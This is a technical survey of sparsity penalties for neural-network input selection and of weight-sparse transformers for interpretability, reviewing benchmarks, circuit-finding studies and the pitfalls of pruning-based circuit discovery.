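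Lemhadri and colleagues say that the later layers need no penalty, but rescaling can still evade the penalty in principle. Dividing θ and the first-layer weights by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 leaves the function computed by the hidden part unchanged. In a network with one hidden layer, two spare ReLU units can replace the lost part of the linear connection, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Starting from a trained network may keep training away from such solutions, but the constraint does not exclude them. An L2 penalty on the later weights would exclude them.

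### Switches that count inputs

A more direct way to keep the list short is to charge for each input, whatever the size of its weights. Put a random switch in front of every input, and let p_k be the probability that switch k is on. The expected number of inputs in use is the sum of these probabilities, which changes smoothly, unlike the L0 count. Training then minimises

expected loss + λ · Σ p_k

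With the weights and the other switches held fixed, the expected loss is linear in p_k. Suppose λ is 0.01. If having input k lowers the loss by 0.03, raising p_k lowers the total of loss and penalty, so p_k goes to 1. If the input lowers the loss by only 0.002, p_k goes to 0. So λ is the amount by which an input must lower the loss to be kept, and rescaling the weights doesn't change this threshold.

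A switch with only two positions gives gradient descent no smooth path from off to on. Yamada and colleagues' stochastic gates (2020) therefore replace each switch with a random value that can be 0, 1 or anything in between. Luo and Halabi object that this method needs a cutoff for inputs with weak signals, and that it never completely excludes unselected inputs during training or prediction. Incomplete exclusion makes it harder to tell which inputs a unit depends on, because if a gate reduces a signal to 1%, the next layer can restore it by multiplying by 100.

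### Penalising sensitivity itself

All these methods act on weights or gates. Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, propose Deep Lasso, which penalises how sensitive the loss is to each input:

α · loss + (1 − α) · Σ ‖∂loss/∂x_k‖

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. For each input, the program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to that input at every training example, then takes the length of the vector of these derivatives. After training, it ranks the inputs by these lengths and keeps the top inputs, as many as the developer wants.

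Rescaling doesn't lower this penalty, because it changes neither the function nor its derivatives. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't shrink weights whose effects already cancel, such as the four-unit network's four nonzero weights on x₂, where the derivative is already zero. More typically, the derivatives for unwanted inputs become small without reaching zero. In both cases, the weights have no column of zeros that would identify an unwanted input. Training a new network on only the top-ranked inputs, as Cherepanova and colleagues do in their benchmark, makes the other inputs exactly irrelevant to the new network.

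The sensitivity of the loss also differs from the sensitivity of the function. For a squared error, ∂loss/∂x_k equals 2 · (prediction − right answer) · ∂f/∂x_k, which is zero wherever the prediction is exactly right. In the earlier example of duplicated inputs, x₁ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ both fit perfectly, so both have a Deep Lasso penalty of zero. Penalising the derivatives of the output instead would give them root-mean-square penalties of 1 and 9. Anyone who wants to read what a network computes should therefore penalise the output's derivatives. In a linear model, this output penalty is the ordinary lasso, as Cherepanova and colleagues note.

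Whether a unit drops inputs also depends on how the penalty combines them. Huang and colleagues describe earlier penalties on the overall size of the gradient, which treat all directions alike. These make a network less sensitive in general, without particularly encouraging it to concentrate its sensitivity on a few inputs. Adding up a separate length for each input does encourage this.

### One list for each unit

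Most of these methods choose one list of inputs for the whole network. A digit classifier may need hundreds of pixels even if each of its units could work with only five, so producing a short list for each unit requires a different penalty.

Compare two first layers, each with four inputs and four units:

| First layer | Inputs per unit | Group lasso by input | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit has a weight of 1 on its own input | 1 | 4 | 4 |
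| Each unit has weights of 0.5 or −0.5 on all four inputs | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Every column has length 1 in both layers, so the group lasso doesn't distinguish the layers, although only the units in the first are easy to read. Once one unit has a large weight on an input, a small weight from another unit adds almost nothing to the column's length. For a first-layer unit, the right group is the single weight between that unit and the input, and its length is its absolute value. L1 is therefore the natural penalty for giving each first-layer unit a short list of inputs, although it is poor at removing inputs from a whole network. Scardapane and colleagues' sparse group lasso adds L1 to the group lasso to pursue both goals.

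The name "group lasso" can also refer to a penalty that doesn't make a unit drop inputs. In *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference* (2020), the standard version groups all the weights entering a unit, so it removes whole units and leaves the remaining ones with as many inputs as before. The version that groups weights by input is called "reversed".

For a unit in a later layer to depend on few inputs, the units below it also have to share inputs, which the group lasso encourages and L1 does not. Suppose a second-layer unit draws on two first-layer units, each with two weights of 1. If both use x₁ and x₂, the first-layer weight matrix has two nonzero columns of length √2, and the group lasso penalty is 2.83. If one uses x₁ and x₂ and the other uses x₃ and x₄, there are four columns of length 1, and the penalty is 4. The L1 penalty is 4 in both cases.

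This works for a single later unit only if the columns belong to that unit alone. One solution is to give every such unit its own small network, as DAGMA does for each variable it predicts, and to apply the group lasso inside each network. The units then can't share intermediate results. With 784 pixels, 100 units that each have their own first layer of ten units need 784,000 first-layer weights, ten times as many as a shared first layer of 100 units.

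A penalty on derivatives avoids the duplication. For every unit u and input k, it takes the vector of ∂u/∂x_k values over the training examples, then sums the lengths of these vectors. Each pair needs its own term, because combining all the units into one length per input would again put only a small penalty on many units using the same input. But for hidden units, this penalty is no longer invariant to rescaling, which can make all of a ReLU unit's derivatives 100 times smaller without changing the network's output. Dividing each derivative by the standard deviation of the unit's values over the data would fix this.

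## Do penalised networks keep fewer inputs, and the right ones?

A strong enough penalty always shortens the list of inputs, because every penalised weight is zero when λ is high enough. Showing that the remaining inputs are the right ones is harder, because researchers need data whose true inputs they know. They usually simulate such data or add useless inputs to a real dataset.

An input is right if it influences the quantity the network predicts. Whether it does depends on the data, not the network. If a network picks the wrong inputs, its columns of zeros still correctly show which inputs it ignores.

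### Recovering known links between time series

Tank and colleagues tested the group lasso on detecting Granger causality. One time series Granger-causes another if its past helps predict the other's next value, beyond what the rest of the data provide. This need not be causation in the ordinary sense. In their model, each series is an unknown function of the pasts of all the series, plus noise. Series j does not Granger-cause series i if the function for i does not depend on j's past.

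A separate network predicted each series, just as DAGMA uses one for each variable, so that a column of zero weights could remove series j from one prediction but not the others. Each network received the last K values of every series and had one hidden layer of 10 units. The basic penalty grouped all the weights from series j across the K time steps, and a shrinkage step set many of these groups to exactly zero.

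Most of the tests used the Lorenz-96 system, a simplified climate model whose variables form a ring. Variable i changes at the rate

(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) · xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F

where F is a constant that makes the system more chaotic as it grows. Each variable depends directly on four variables, including itself, so in a system of 20 the right list has 4 inputs and leaves out 16.

Tank and colleagues varied λ and recorded which links survived. Their score, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a true link outlasts a false one as λ rises. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ordering scores 100%. They also tried an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. These are the averages over five simulated datasets:

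| Network | F = 10, 500 time points | F = 10, 1,000 time points | F = 40, 500 time points | F = 40, 1,000 time points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.7% | 99.1% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| LSTM | 76.1% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 96.25% |

The ordinary networks in this table used a hierarchical version of the group lasso. It penalises a weight on the latest value once and a weight on the value five steps back five times. This helps when nobody knows how far back to look. With F = 20, the plain group lasso scored 89.2% when the networks received 5 past values of each series, but only 84.2% when they received 20. The hierarchical version scored 94.5% and 94.3%.

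A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a good list of inputs, because the user still has to choose λ. Tank and colleagues illustrate this with ten linear series, each depending on the last three steps of itself and two others. At λ = 0.01, the network for one series kept some false inputs and used steps from too far back for some true ones, but at λ = 0.037 its selection was almost exactly right.

They also used the DREAM3 challenge, five simulated datasets of gene activity with 100 genes and only 966 time points each. The LSTM had a higher AUROC than three earlier methods on all five. The ordinary network beat those methods on two datasets, tied with the best of them on one, and was slightly behind on the other two.

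### How much the penalty contributes

These results don't show how much of the success came from the penalty, or from using a neural network at all. Horváth, Sultan and Ombao (2022), in *Granger Causality Using Neural Networks*, repeated the tests and added a penalised linear model. On a Lorenz-96 system with 20 variables and F = 20, the average AUROC over three random starts was:

| Model | 250 time points | 750 time points | 1,500 time points |
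|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 83.9% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary network | 88.5% | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| LSTM | 50.8% | 73.0% | 98.2% |

The linear model found the right inputs nearly as well as the ordinary network, although the system is far from linear. Its predictions were almost always the worst, but a model doesn't have to predict well to find the right inputs. Horváth and colleagues explain that an input only has to lower the loss enough to stop the penalty from removing it. A linear model can still miss an input completely. For example, if the output is x² and x is equally likely to be positive or negative, the best linear weight on x is zero.

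The gene data were much harder. AUROC can be misleading when true links are rare. Suppose 200 of 9,900 possible links are real. A list with 90% of the real links and 10% of the false ones scores well on AUROC, but it contains 180 real links and 970 false ones. Horváth and colleagues therefore report AUPR, which is roughly the share of listed links that are real, averaged over lists that include more and more of the real links. The ordinary network scored between 21.8% and 39.4% on the five datasets, and the linear model between 17.6% and 29.8%. None of the ten models tested reached 50% on any dataset. The ordinary network also beat the LSTM on all five, whereas the LSTM had done better in the original study, so which network does better seems to depend heavily on tuning.

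Strictly speaking, their networks didn't have fewer inputs either. They used a standard optimiser without a shrinkage step, so no weights reached exactly zero. They then chose a cutoff by looking at the results.

*CausalCompass* (2026) tested the penalty directly by removing it from Tank and colleagues' method. On linear data with ten series and 1,000 time points, AUROC fell from 89.5% to 76.8% and AUPR from 79.2% to 52.1%. The AUROC standard deviations were 17 and 19 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The unpenalised networks still did much better than guessing.

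*Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a network can learn the links without a sparsity penalty. It trains networks with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, and finds the links by comparing the distributions of the networks' prediction errors. This worked on Lorenz-96 data with 20 variables, though in only two random runs. If this result holds up, a sparsity penalty is not necessary for learning the right dependences, but it does let someone read them from the weights without further tests on data.

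### Useless, noisy and redundant inputs

Real datasets rarely come with a list of the true inputs. Cherepanova and colleagues added three kinds of inputs to 12 real datasets: random noise, noisy copies of existing inputs, and products of two existing inputs. Each selection method ranked all the inputs and kept as many as the original dataset had. They then trained a new network on each method's selected inputs and ranked the methods by how well these networks predicted.

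The table shows each method's average rank across the 12 datasets when half the inputs had been added to the original ones and the new network was an ordinary one. Lower is better. XGBoost builds many decision trees rather than a neural network.

| Selection method | Random noise | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 8.08 | 8.00 | 4.50 |
| Group lasso on the first layer | 4.91 | 4.75 | 3.92 |
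| Adaptive group lasso | 4.33 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| LassoNet | 5.16 | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| XGBoost | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 2.58 | 2.67 |

All the penalties helped when the added inputs were noise, but those that act on first-layer weights did worse than XGBoost and a simple statistical test of each input on its own (average rank 2.66). According to Cherepanova and colleagues, the lasso-based methods were more likely to rank random inputs highly.

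The simple test failed on noisy copies, where its average rank worsened to 7.33, probably because a noisy copy of a useful input is itself related to the answer. Deep Lasso, which penalises the derivatives of the loss, did best in the hardest settings. Its average rank was 1.42, compared with 2.58 for XGBoost, when three quarters of the inputs were noisy copies, and 2.17, compared with 5.00 for XGBoost, when three quarters were products.

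The methods' ranks don't show how much selection changed accuracy. With half the inputs random, every selection method gave an accuracy between 81.0% and 81.4% on a particle-physics dataset, compared with 79.8% without selection. On a dataset of hand gestures, the network's accuracy was 46.6% without selection, 48.5% with Deep Lasso, and 59.4% with inputs chosen by a random forest, a method based on decision trees.

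This is good evidence that penalties can help prediction, but weaker evidence that they find the right inputs. The benchmark fixed the number of inputs each method kept, so it didn't test whether a penalty stops at the right number. There is also no correct list to compare against, because some of the original inputs may be useless and a product of two inputs can be more useful than either one. When products were included, LassoNet did no better on average than keeping every input.

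### Why correlated inputs make the selection unstable

The selection methods agreed most about random inputs and least about products, which repeat information from other inputs. Suppose the answer is x₁ plus noise with the same variance as x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. In a sample of 100 examples, x₂ will fit the answers better than x₁ about 24% of the time. With 1,000 examples, this falls to about 1%. If the correlation were only 0.5, x₂ would almost never fit better, even with 100 examples.

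The selection can also change between training runs on the same data. If x₁ and x₂ are almost interchangeable, training may keep either one, depending on the network's random starting weights.

Huang and colleagues measured how much the selected inputs changed from one run to another, both for LassoNet and for their Adversarial LassoNet, which also trains on slightly altered examples. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs that both runs selected divided by the number that at least one selected. The last column shows this index converted into the share of each run's selected inputs that the other run also selected, assuming both runs selected equally many.

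| Dataset | Method | Jaccard index | Shared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | LassoNet | 0.456 | 63% |
| Coloured digits | Adversarial LassoNet | 0.519 | 68% |
| Mouse proteins | LassoNet | 0.66 | 80% |
| Mouse proteins | Adversarial LassoNet | 0.71 | 83% |

Even with the more stable method, about a third of the inputs selected on the coloured digits changed between runs. The overlap is still far greater than chance would give, since the networks kept only about 3% of the inputs. Huang and colleagues didn't vary the correlation between inputs, so the figures include instability from every cause, not just correlated inputs.

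If the list of inputs changes with the random seed, a biologist can't rely on it to learn which proteins are related to a condition, though it can still be used to understand what the particular network it came from computes.

The coloured digits also show that a penalty can keep inputs that predict well only because of a coincidence in the training data. Nothing in the penalty distinguishes these from inputs with a lasting relationship to the label. In the training images, a digit's colour was correlated with its label. LassoNet classified 84.6% of similar images correctly, but only 47.3% when the correlation changed. Adversarial LassoNet got 85.5% and 51.7%, so it still relied heavily on colour.

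On six ordinary datasets, both methods predicted well from 50 inputs. With 50 of MNIST's 784 pixels, LassoNet classified 88.5% of images correctly, Adversarial LassoNet 89.4% and Deep Lasso 86.0%. Adversarial LassoNet had the highest accuracy on four of the six datasets, though often by less than the variation between runs.

Adversarial LassoNet lost its advantage over LassoNet when it had to keep fewer inputs. On a lung-cancer dataset with 1,264 measurements per sample, it got 76.4% right with 256 inputs, while LassoNet got 62.1% with 272. With about 120 inputs, LassoNet got 72.1% and Adversarial LassoNet only 52.9%. The test set held a fifth of the dataset's 87 samples, so each test sample accounts for almost six percentage points of a single run's accuracy.

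### Is true dependence sparse?

A short list of inputs can only be right if the true dependence is sparse. The Lorenz-96 tests are designed so that it is, or nearly so. The equations give each variable four direct influences, but the networks received the system's state only every 0.05 time units. During each interval, effects can spread from one variable to another, so a variable's next value depends at least slightly on more than four variables.

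Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, looked for sparsity in eight simulated robotics tasks. In each task, the simulator computes the next state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, from the current state and the robot's action. They used the simulator's code to calculate the exact derivative of every next-state variable with respect to every current-state variable, for a million steps per task, while a trained controller operated the robot.

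In four of the eight tasks, every derivative was nonzero at some step. In the other four, between 5% and 19% of the state derivatives were always zero. Every action variable affected every state variable at some point in all eight tasks. These percentages are upper limits, because a derivative that was zero throughout the sample might be nonzero in a state the robot never reached.

Many more derivatives were zero some of the time. In one task, a robot finger spins an object, and more derivatives were zero when the finger wasn't touching it. In another, a cup has to catch a ball on a string, and the pattern of zeros changed when the string became taut. These zeros usually lasted fewer than 50 steps, in episodes of up to 1,000.

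Any penalty that works by setting columns to zero has a problem when an input matters only some of the time. While the string is slack, the ball's motion doesn't depend on the cup, but the network must keep its weights on the cup's position for when the string is taut. The list of inputs for the whole task would be long, although the list for any given moment might be short.

Pandaram and colleagues probably understate how sparse these systems are for practical purposes, because they counted a derivative as zero only if it was smaller than 10⁻¹⁵. On a level track, a cart's position has no effect on how a pole balanced on it moves. Yet they found no derivatives that were always zero in their cart-and-pole task, which might be due to the ends of the track or rounding errors. With a larger tolerance, there could be far fewer effective inputs.

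They also trained ordinary networks, with two layers of 512 units, to predict the next state. The networks' derivatives had several orders of magnitude fewer zeros than the true derivatives. An L1 penalty on the derivatives produced more zeros but made the predictions worse. Penalising only the derivatives that should have been zero increased sparsity without harming prediction, but this requires knowing in advance which derivatives those are. Even then, the networks fell far short of the true pattern.

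### Short lists for individual units

The tests so far concern the inputs of a whole network, even when each series has its own network. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) looked at individual units. Their networks recognised spoken digits from channels that each carried one band of sound frequencies. Every unit started with a weight on every channel, and they applied an L1 penalty to those weights.

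The penalty set most of the weights to zero. In the network shown in detail, each unit's remaining weights were concentrated in a limited range of frequencies, which differed between units. Few weights remained on channels that were nearly always silent, whereas ordinary training leaves weights on MNIST's corner pixels.

Some evidence suggests these were sensible inputs to keep. When Adorante and colleagues wired each unit to neighbouring frequencies before training, the networks were more accurate than with random wiring. This advantage disappeared when they scrambled the order of the frequencies. The L1 penalty also improved accuracy, but it didn't match the hand-designed wiring, and the ranges it produced were broad and overlapping.

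In the same network, 26 units lost all their weights on the sound channels. They could still receive signals from other units, so they weren't necessarily useless. But a count of inputs per unit would make them look like the most readable units in the network.

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, report a much more severe loss of units, but they made activations sparse, not weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on networks that encode simple images, and gradually reduced how many of the 8,192 units could be active at once from 500 to 50. By the end, 34.4% of the units were dead (active for fewer than one image in 1,000) on one dataset and 62.7% on a more complex one. With an L1 penalty on activations, the figures were 41.7% and 90.6%. Another 100 passes through the data revived almost none of the units on the first dataset and only about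 3% on the second.

Roy and colleagues' evidence doesn't justify applying their general conclusion, that extreme sparsity destroys interpretability, to weight penalties. A limit on activations makes units compete to be active, so a unit that is rarely active may stop learning. A weight penalty doesn't create this competition, although it can also disable a unit by removing all its inputs. The networks in the study still reconstructed the images well, and since the images in the simpler dataset varied in only five ways, many of the 8,192 units may have been unnecessary.

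Even when every unit has a short list of direct inputs, an output may depend on many of the network's inputs. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026), Sharma, Goodman and Akarca studied this in recurrent networks, whose hidden units send signals to one another at every time step. Their networks had 16 hidden units and ran for five steps, so a signal from the first step passed through the hidden weights four times. If each unit sends signals to two others, four passes can be enough to reach all 16. An L1 penalty on individual weights doesn't directly limit this spread.

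Sharma and colleagues multiplied the weights along each path from an input to an output and added up the products, counting longer paths less. They compared the totals with the ideal solution for a task in which the network had to average four groups of inputs. The correlation was 0.99 for the path totals but 0.24 for the hidden weights. That contrast is partly an artefact, because shuffling the hidden units would scramble the table of hidden weights without changing what the network computes.

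They then penalised the path totals directly. The resulting networks had larger individual weights but smaller path totals, and the best of them predicted better than the best network with an L1 penalty. The comparison may be unfair to L1, because L1 did best at the weakest of the ten penalty strengths they tried, and an even weaker one might have done better. One weakness of the path penalty is that it takes absolute values only after adding up the paths, so positive and negative paths can cancel in the totals, as in the earlier example of |x|.

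## Does weight sparsity make the units of a language model readable?

Nobody knows the right inputs for each unit of a language model, so researchers can't score their methods as they did on simulated data. They can instead check whether each unit has few connections, whether a person can understand those connections, and whether the resulting explanation matches what the model does.

In a transformer, attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain neurons that work on one position at a time. Each neuron has incoming connections from the residual channels that affect it and outgoing connections to the channels it changes. After the last layer, the model turns the channel values into a probability for every possible next token.

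### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues did not use a penalty to get sparse weights. They fixed the number of nonzero weights directly, with a training step in two parts:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed fraction of the weights, the largest in absolute value, and set the rest to zero.

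A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again if a training step makes it one of the largest. The fraction of weights that are nonzero falls gradually during the first half of training, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. An extra rule leaves every neuron at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to permanently stop activating.

A weight's size is a poor measure of its importance, so this rule may delete useful weights. That can make the model less accurate, but the deleted weights are still exactly zero. Gao and colleagues also tried random switches on individual weights, like the switches on inputs described earlier, and got a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

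The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. Each task was a choice between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave an on/off switch to every node, meaning every neuron, every attention channel, and every point where a layer takes input from a residual channel or adds to one. Switched-off nodes were frozen at their average value over the training text, which is called mean ablation. The researchers then trained only the switches, to minimise the task loss plus the number of nodes left on. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

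Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between its nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. When they switched off only the circuit, the model's performance on that circuit's task collapsed.

Some of the gap comes from the counting method. Pruning removes whole nodes, not individual connections, so weak connections still count if their nodes remain. In a dense model, ten neurons that take input from the same ten channels have 100 connections to them, and all 100 count unless pruning removes a node, even if most are weak.

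Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The clearest example is the task of closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type.

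A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers:

| Token | Quote detector (key) | Quote type (value) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 5 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 5 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

At the end of the string, the head's query is a constant, say 1. The head multiplies the query by each key and weights each position by e raised to the result. An opening quote has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and every other token has a weight of 1. With 20 other tokens, the quote gets 148/168, or 88%, of the attention. The head's output is 0.88 after a double quote and −0.88 after a single one, which is enough for the model to choose the right closing mark.

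The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components are the two neurons, the head's query-key channel and its value channel. Together they have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by reading the weights, without any examples of the task. (Normalisation still makes each component depend slightly on every channel.)

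The description is less exact outside the task. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing it, so describing the query as constant leaves out a little of what it does. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning throughout the text.

### A circuit that counts brackets

A second task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The model does this in three steps:

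1. Each opening bracket sets three residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head adds up these signals and gives every position about the same share. Its output is therefore the average over the text so far, roughly the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens.
3. A second head turns this average into a yes or no. If it is high enough, the head pushes the model towards two closing brackets.

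The second step is weak on long inputs because it averages over tokens. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 tokens give only 0.01, less than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20 tokens. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat.

Gao and colleagues confirmed this on the whole, unpruned model. It failed to close long nested lists correctly, as did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list could also make the unpruned model close the list with two brackets. Correct predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence for an explanation than a low loss on the task used to find it.

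This circuit is much harder to trace from the weights. The table includes a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string:

| Task | Components | Connections to the rest of the model | Average per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing quotes | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |

The bracket figures leave out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task, and that the variable circuit may be too. They chose these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to work out. For the bracket circuit, they deleted some apparently redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that this can hide a component's other functions.

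A model can have very few nonzero weights while some of its important units still have dozens of connections. Each connection also leads to a channel that depends on earlier layers.

### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when each weight matters across all the text a model might see. For each weight, their program does the following:

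1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at each position in a text.
2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Ask a language model to write 100 short Python functions, each of which guesses where the weight matters.
4. Score the functions, keep the best one, and test it on ten other pieces of text.

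One of these functions, for example, is true when the current token is "import" or "from".

The score is based on restoring a removed weight at only some positions. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only where the function is true leaves the loss 1 unit above normal, those positions account for 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the function is false leaves the loss 8 units above normal, those positions account for 20%. The score is the lower of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A weight passes if its score is at least 75%. The function must be true at no more than half of all positions, because a function that is always true would score 100% without explaining anything. A random function that is true half the time scores about 50%.

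Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied this to a sample of nonzero MLP weights in four models: a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained with the same design on the same collection of simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense public model.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably across ten new texts |
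|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because the other two were trained on different kinds of text, and Python may be easier to describe. In Drori's models, sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable description from 1.5% to 9.6%. Even so, more than 80% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had no reliable description. Among weights with a large effect, about a quarter had one.

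The exact percentages depend on which language model writes the functions and on what the functions can express. Using a different language model to write them changed the pass rate by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best score was −0.98 when functions could look only at the current token and 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens. Even these functions can't easily express something like "this phrase refers to a person", so some weights may have failed only because their role is hard to write in Python.

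Looking at a neuron's individual weights can also show more than looking at the neuron as a whole. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron is strongly positive on words like "whispered" and "announced", so it could naturally be labeled "speech verbs". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 incoming weights with the strongest effects, out of 86 that are nonzero. Six respond to speech verbs, three push the neuron down on words like "thought" and "believed", one pushes it down on "would" and "could", seven respond to punctuation, and three respond to more specific patterns. The effects of the other 66 were too small to measure, so the neuron has a fan-in of 86 but perhaps only 20 effective inputs on ordinary text.

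A description of when a weight matters leaves out the weight's effect. If one weight raises a neuron's value on digits and another lowers it, "matters on digits" can describe both. Removing weights one at a time can also make weights that matter look unimportant. If either of two weights is enough to produce a signal, removing just one may change nothing.

### When pruning finds circuits that the model does not use

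Drori also replicated the main experiment of Gao and colleagues, using English stories instead of Python. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name and for choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names. For choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted connections, so the advantage of sparse models does not come only from counting connections.

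But pruning also found a circuit where it should not have, for a task the model had no reason to have learned. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The circuit had about 30 nodes and got more than 95% of the answers right. The circuit for the ordinary pronoun task was smaller, at about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring.

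Removing parts of a network can create behaviour that the whole network doesn't have. Take two units that both equal x₂, and an output that subtracts one from the other:

h₁ = x₂

h₂ = x₂

output = h₁ − h₂

The output is always zero, so it doesn't depend on x₂. Freezing h₂ at its average value, m, changes the output to x₂ − m, which does depend on x₂. A pruning program designed to find an output that tracks x₂ could therefore find one here, even though the original network has none. A network with thousands of nodes has many such combinations. Researchers had already found that similar methods could produce good image classifiers from networks with random weights.

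Normalisation also means that pruning can amplify a weak signal. Suppose four channels have values 0.1, 3, 4 and 0, and the first pushes the output slightly towards the right answer. RMSNorm divides by about 2.5, so the first channel becomes 0.04 and hardly matters. If pruning sets the other channels to zero, RMSNorm divides by only 0.05, and the first channel becomes 2, which is 50 times larger than in the full model. When Drori kept the divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger.

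Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. In another circuit, pruning removed the mechanism that directs an attention head to the name in the sentence. The pruned head spread its attention evenly, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were close to zero on every word except the name.

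The most practical test used new inputs. In the two-name task, the right pronoun matches the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of these found only this wrong rule, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender cases right, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

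A researcher who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler components suggested a remedy in a reply to Drori. The test would remove random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or the subset that an adversary finds most damaging, instead of always removing all of them. If the outside nodes are irrelevant, the circuit should still work whichever ones are removed. In the example above, the supposed circuit fails when h₂ is left on. An unrestricted adversary could exploit random noise and break a correct circuit, so the researcher suggested making it choose one subset for a whole batch of examples.

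Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is a weak test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter one, requires that each supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on other texts without affecting the result. They found this much harder to satisfy and say that their circuits do not fully meet it. But they also argued that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the nonsense circuit.

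But Drori's circuits may be less faithful than theirs. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that the results are little evidence about sparse training itself. This seems right. The four components of the quote-closing circuit have 41 connections even without pruning, because the other weights are exactly zero. Only the further claim that 9 of the 41 perform the task depends on pruning. The bracket circuit also has independent support, since it correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model.

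### Sparse connections for dense models

Sparse models would be impractical even with a perfect pruning method. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on these blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else, so scattered zeros save little time. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to catch up with dense ones. So far, they have kept models readable only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights.

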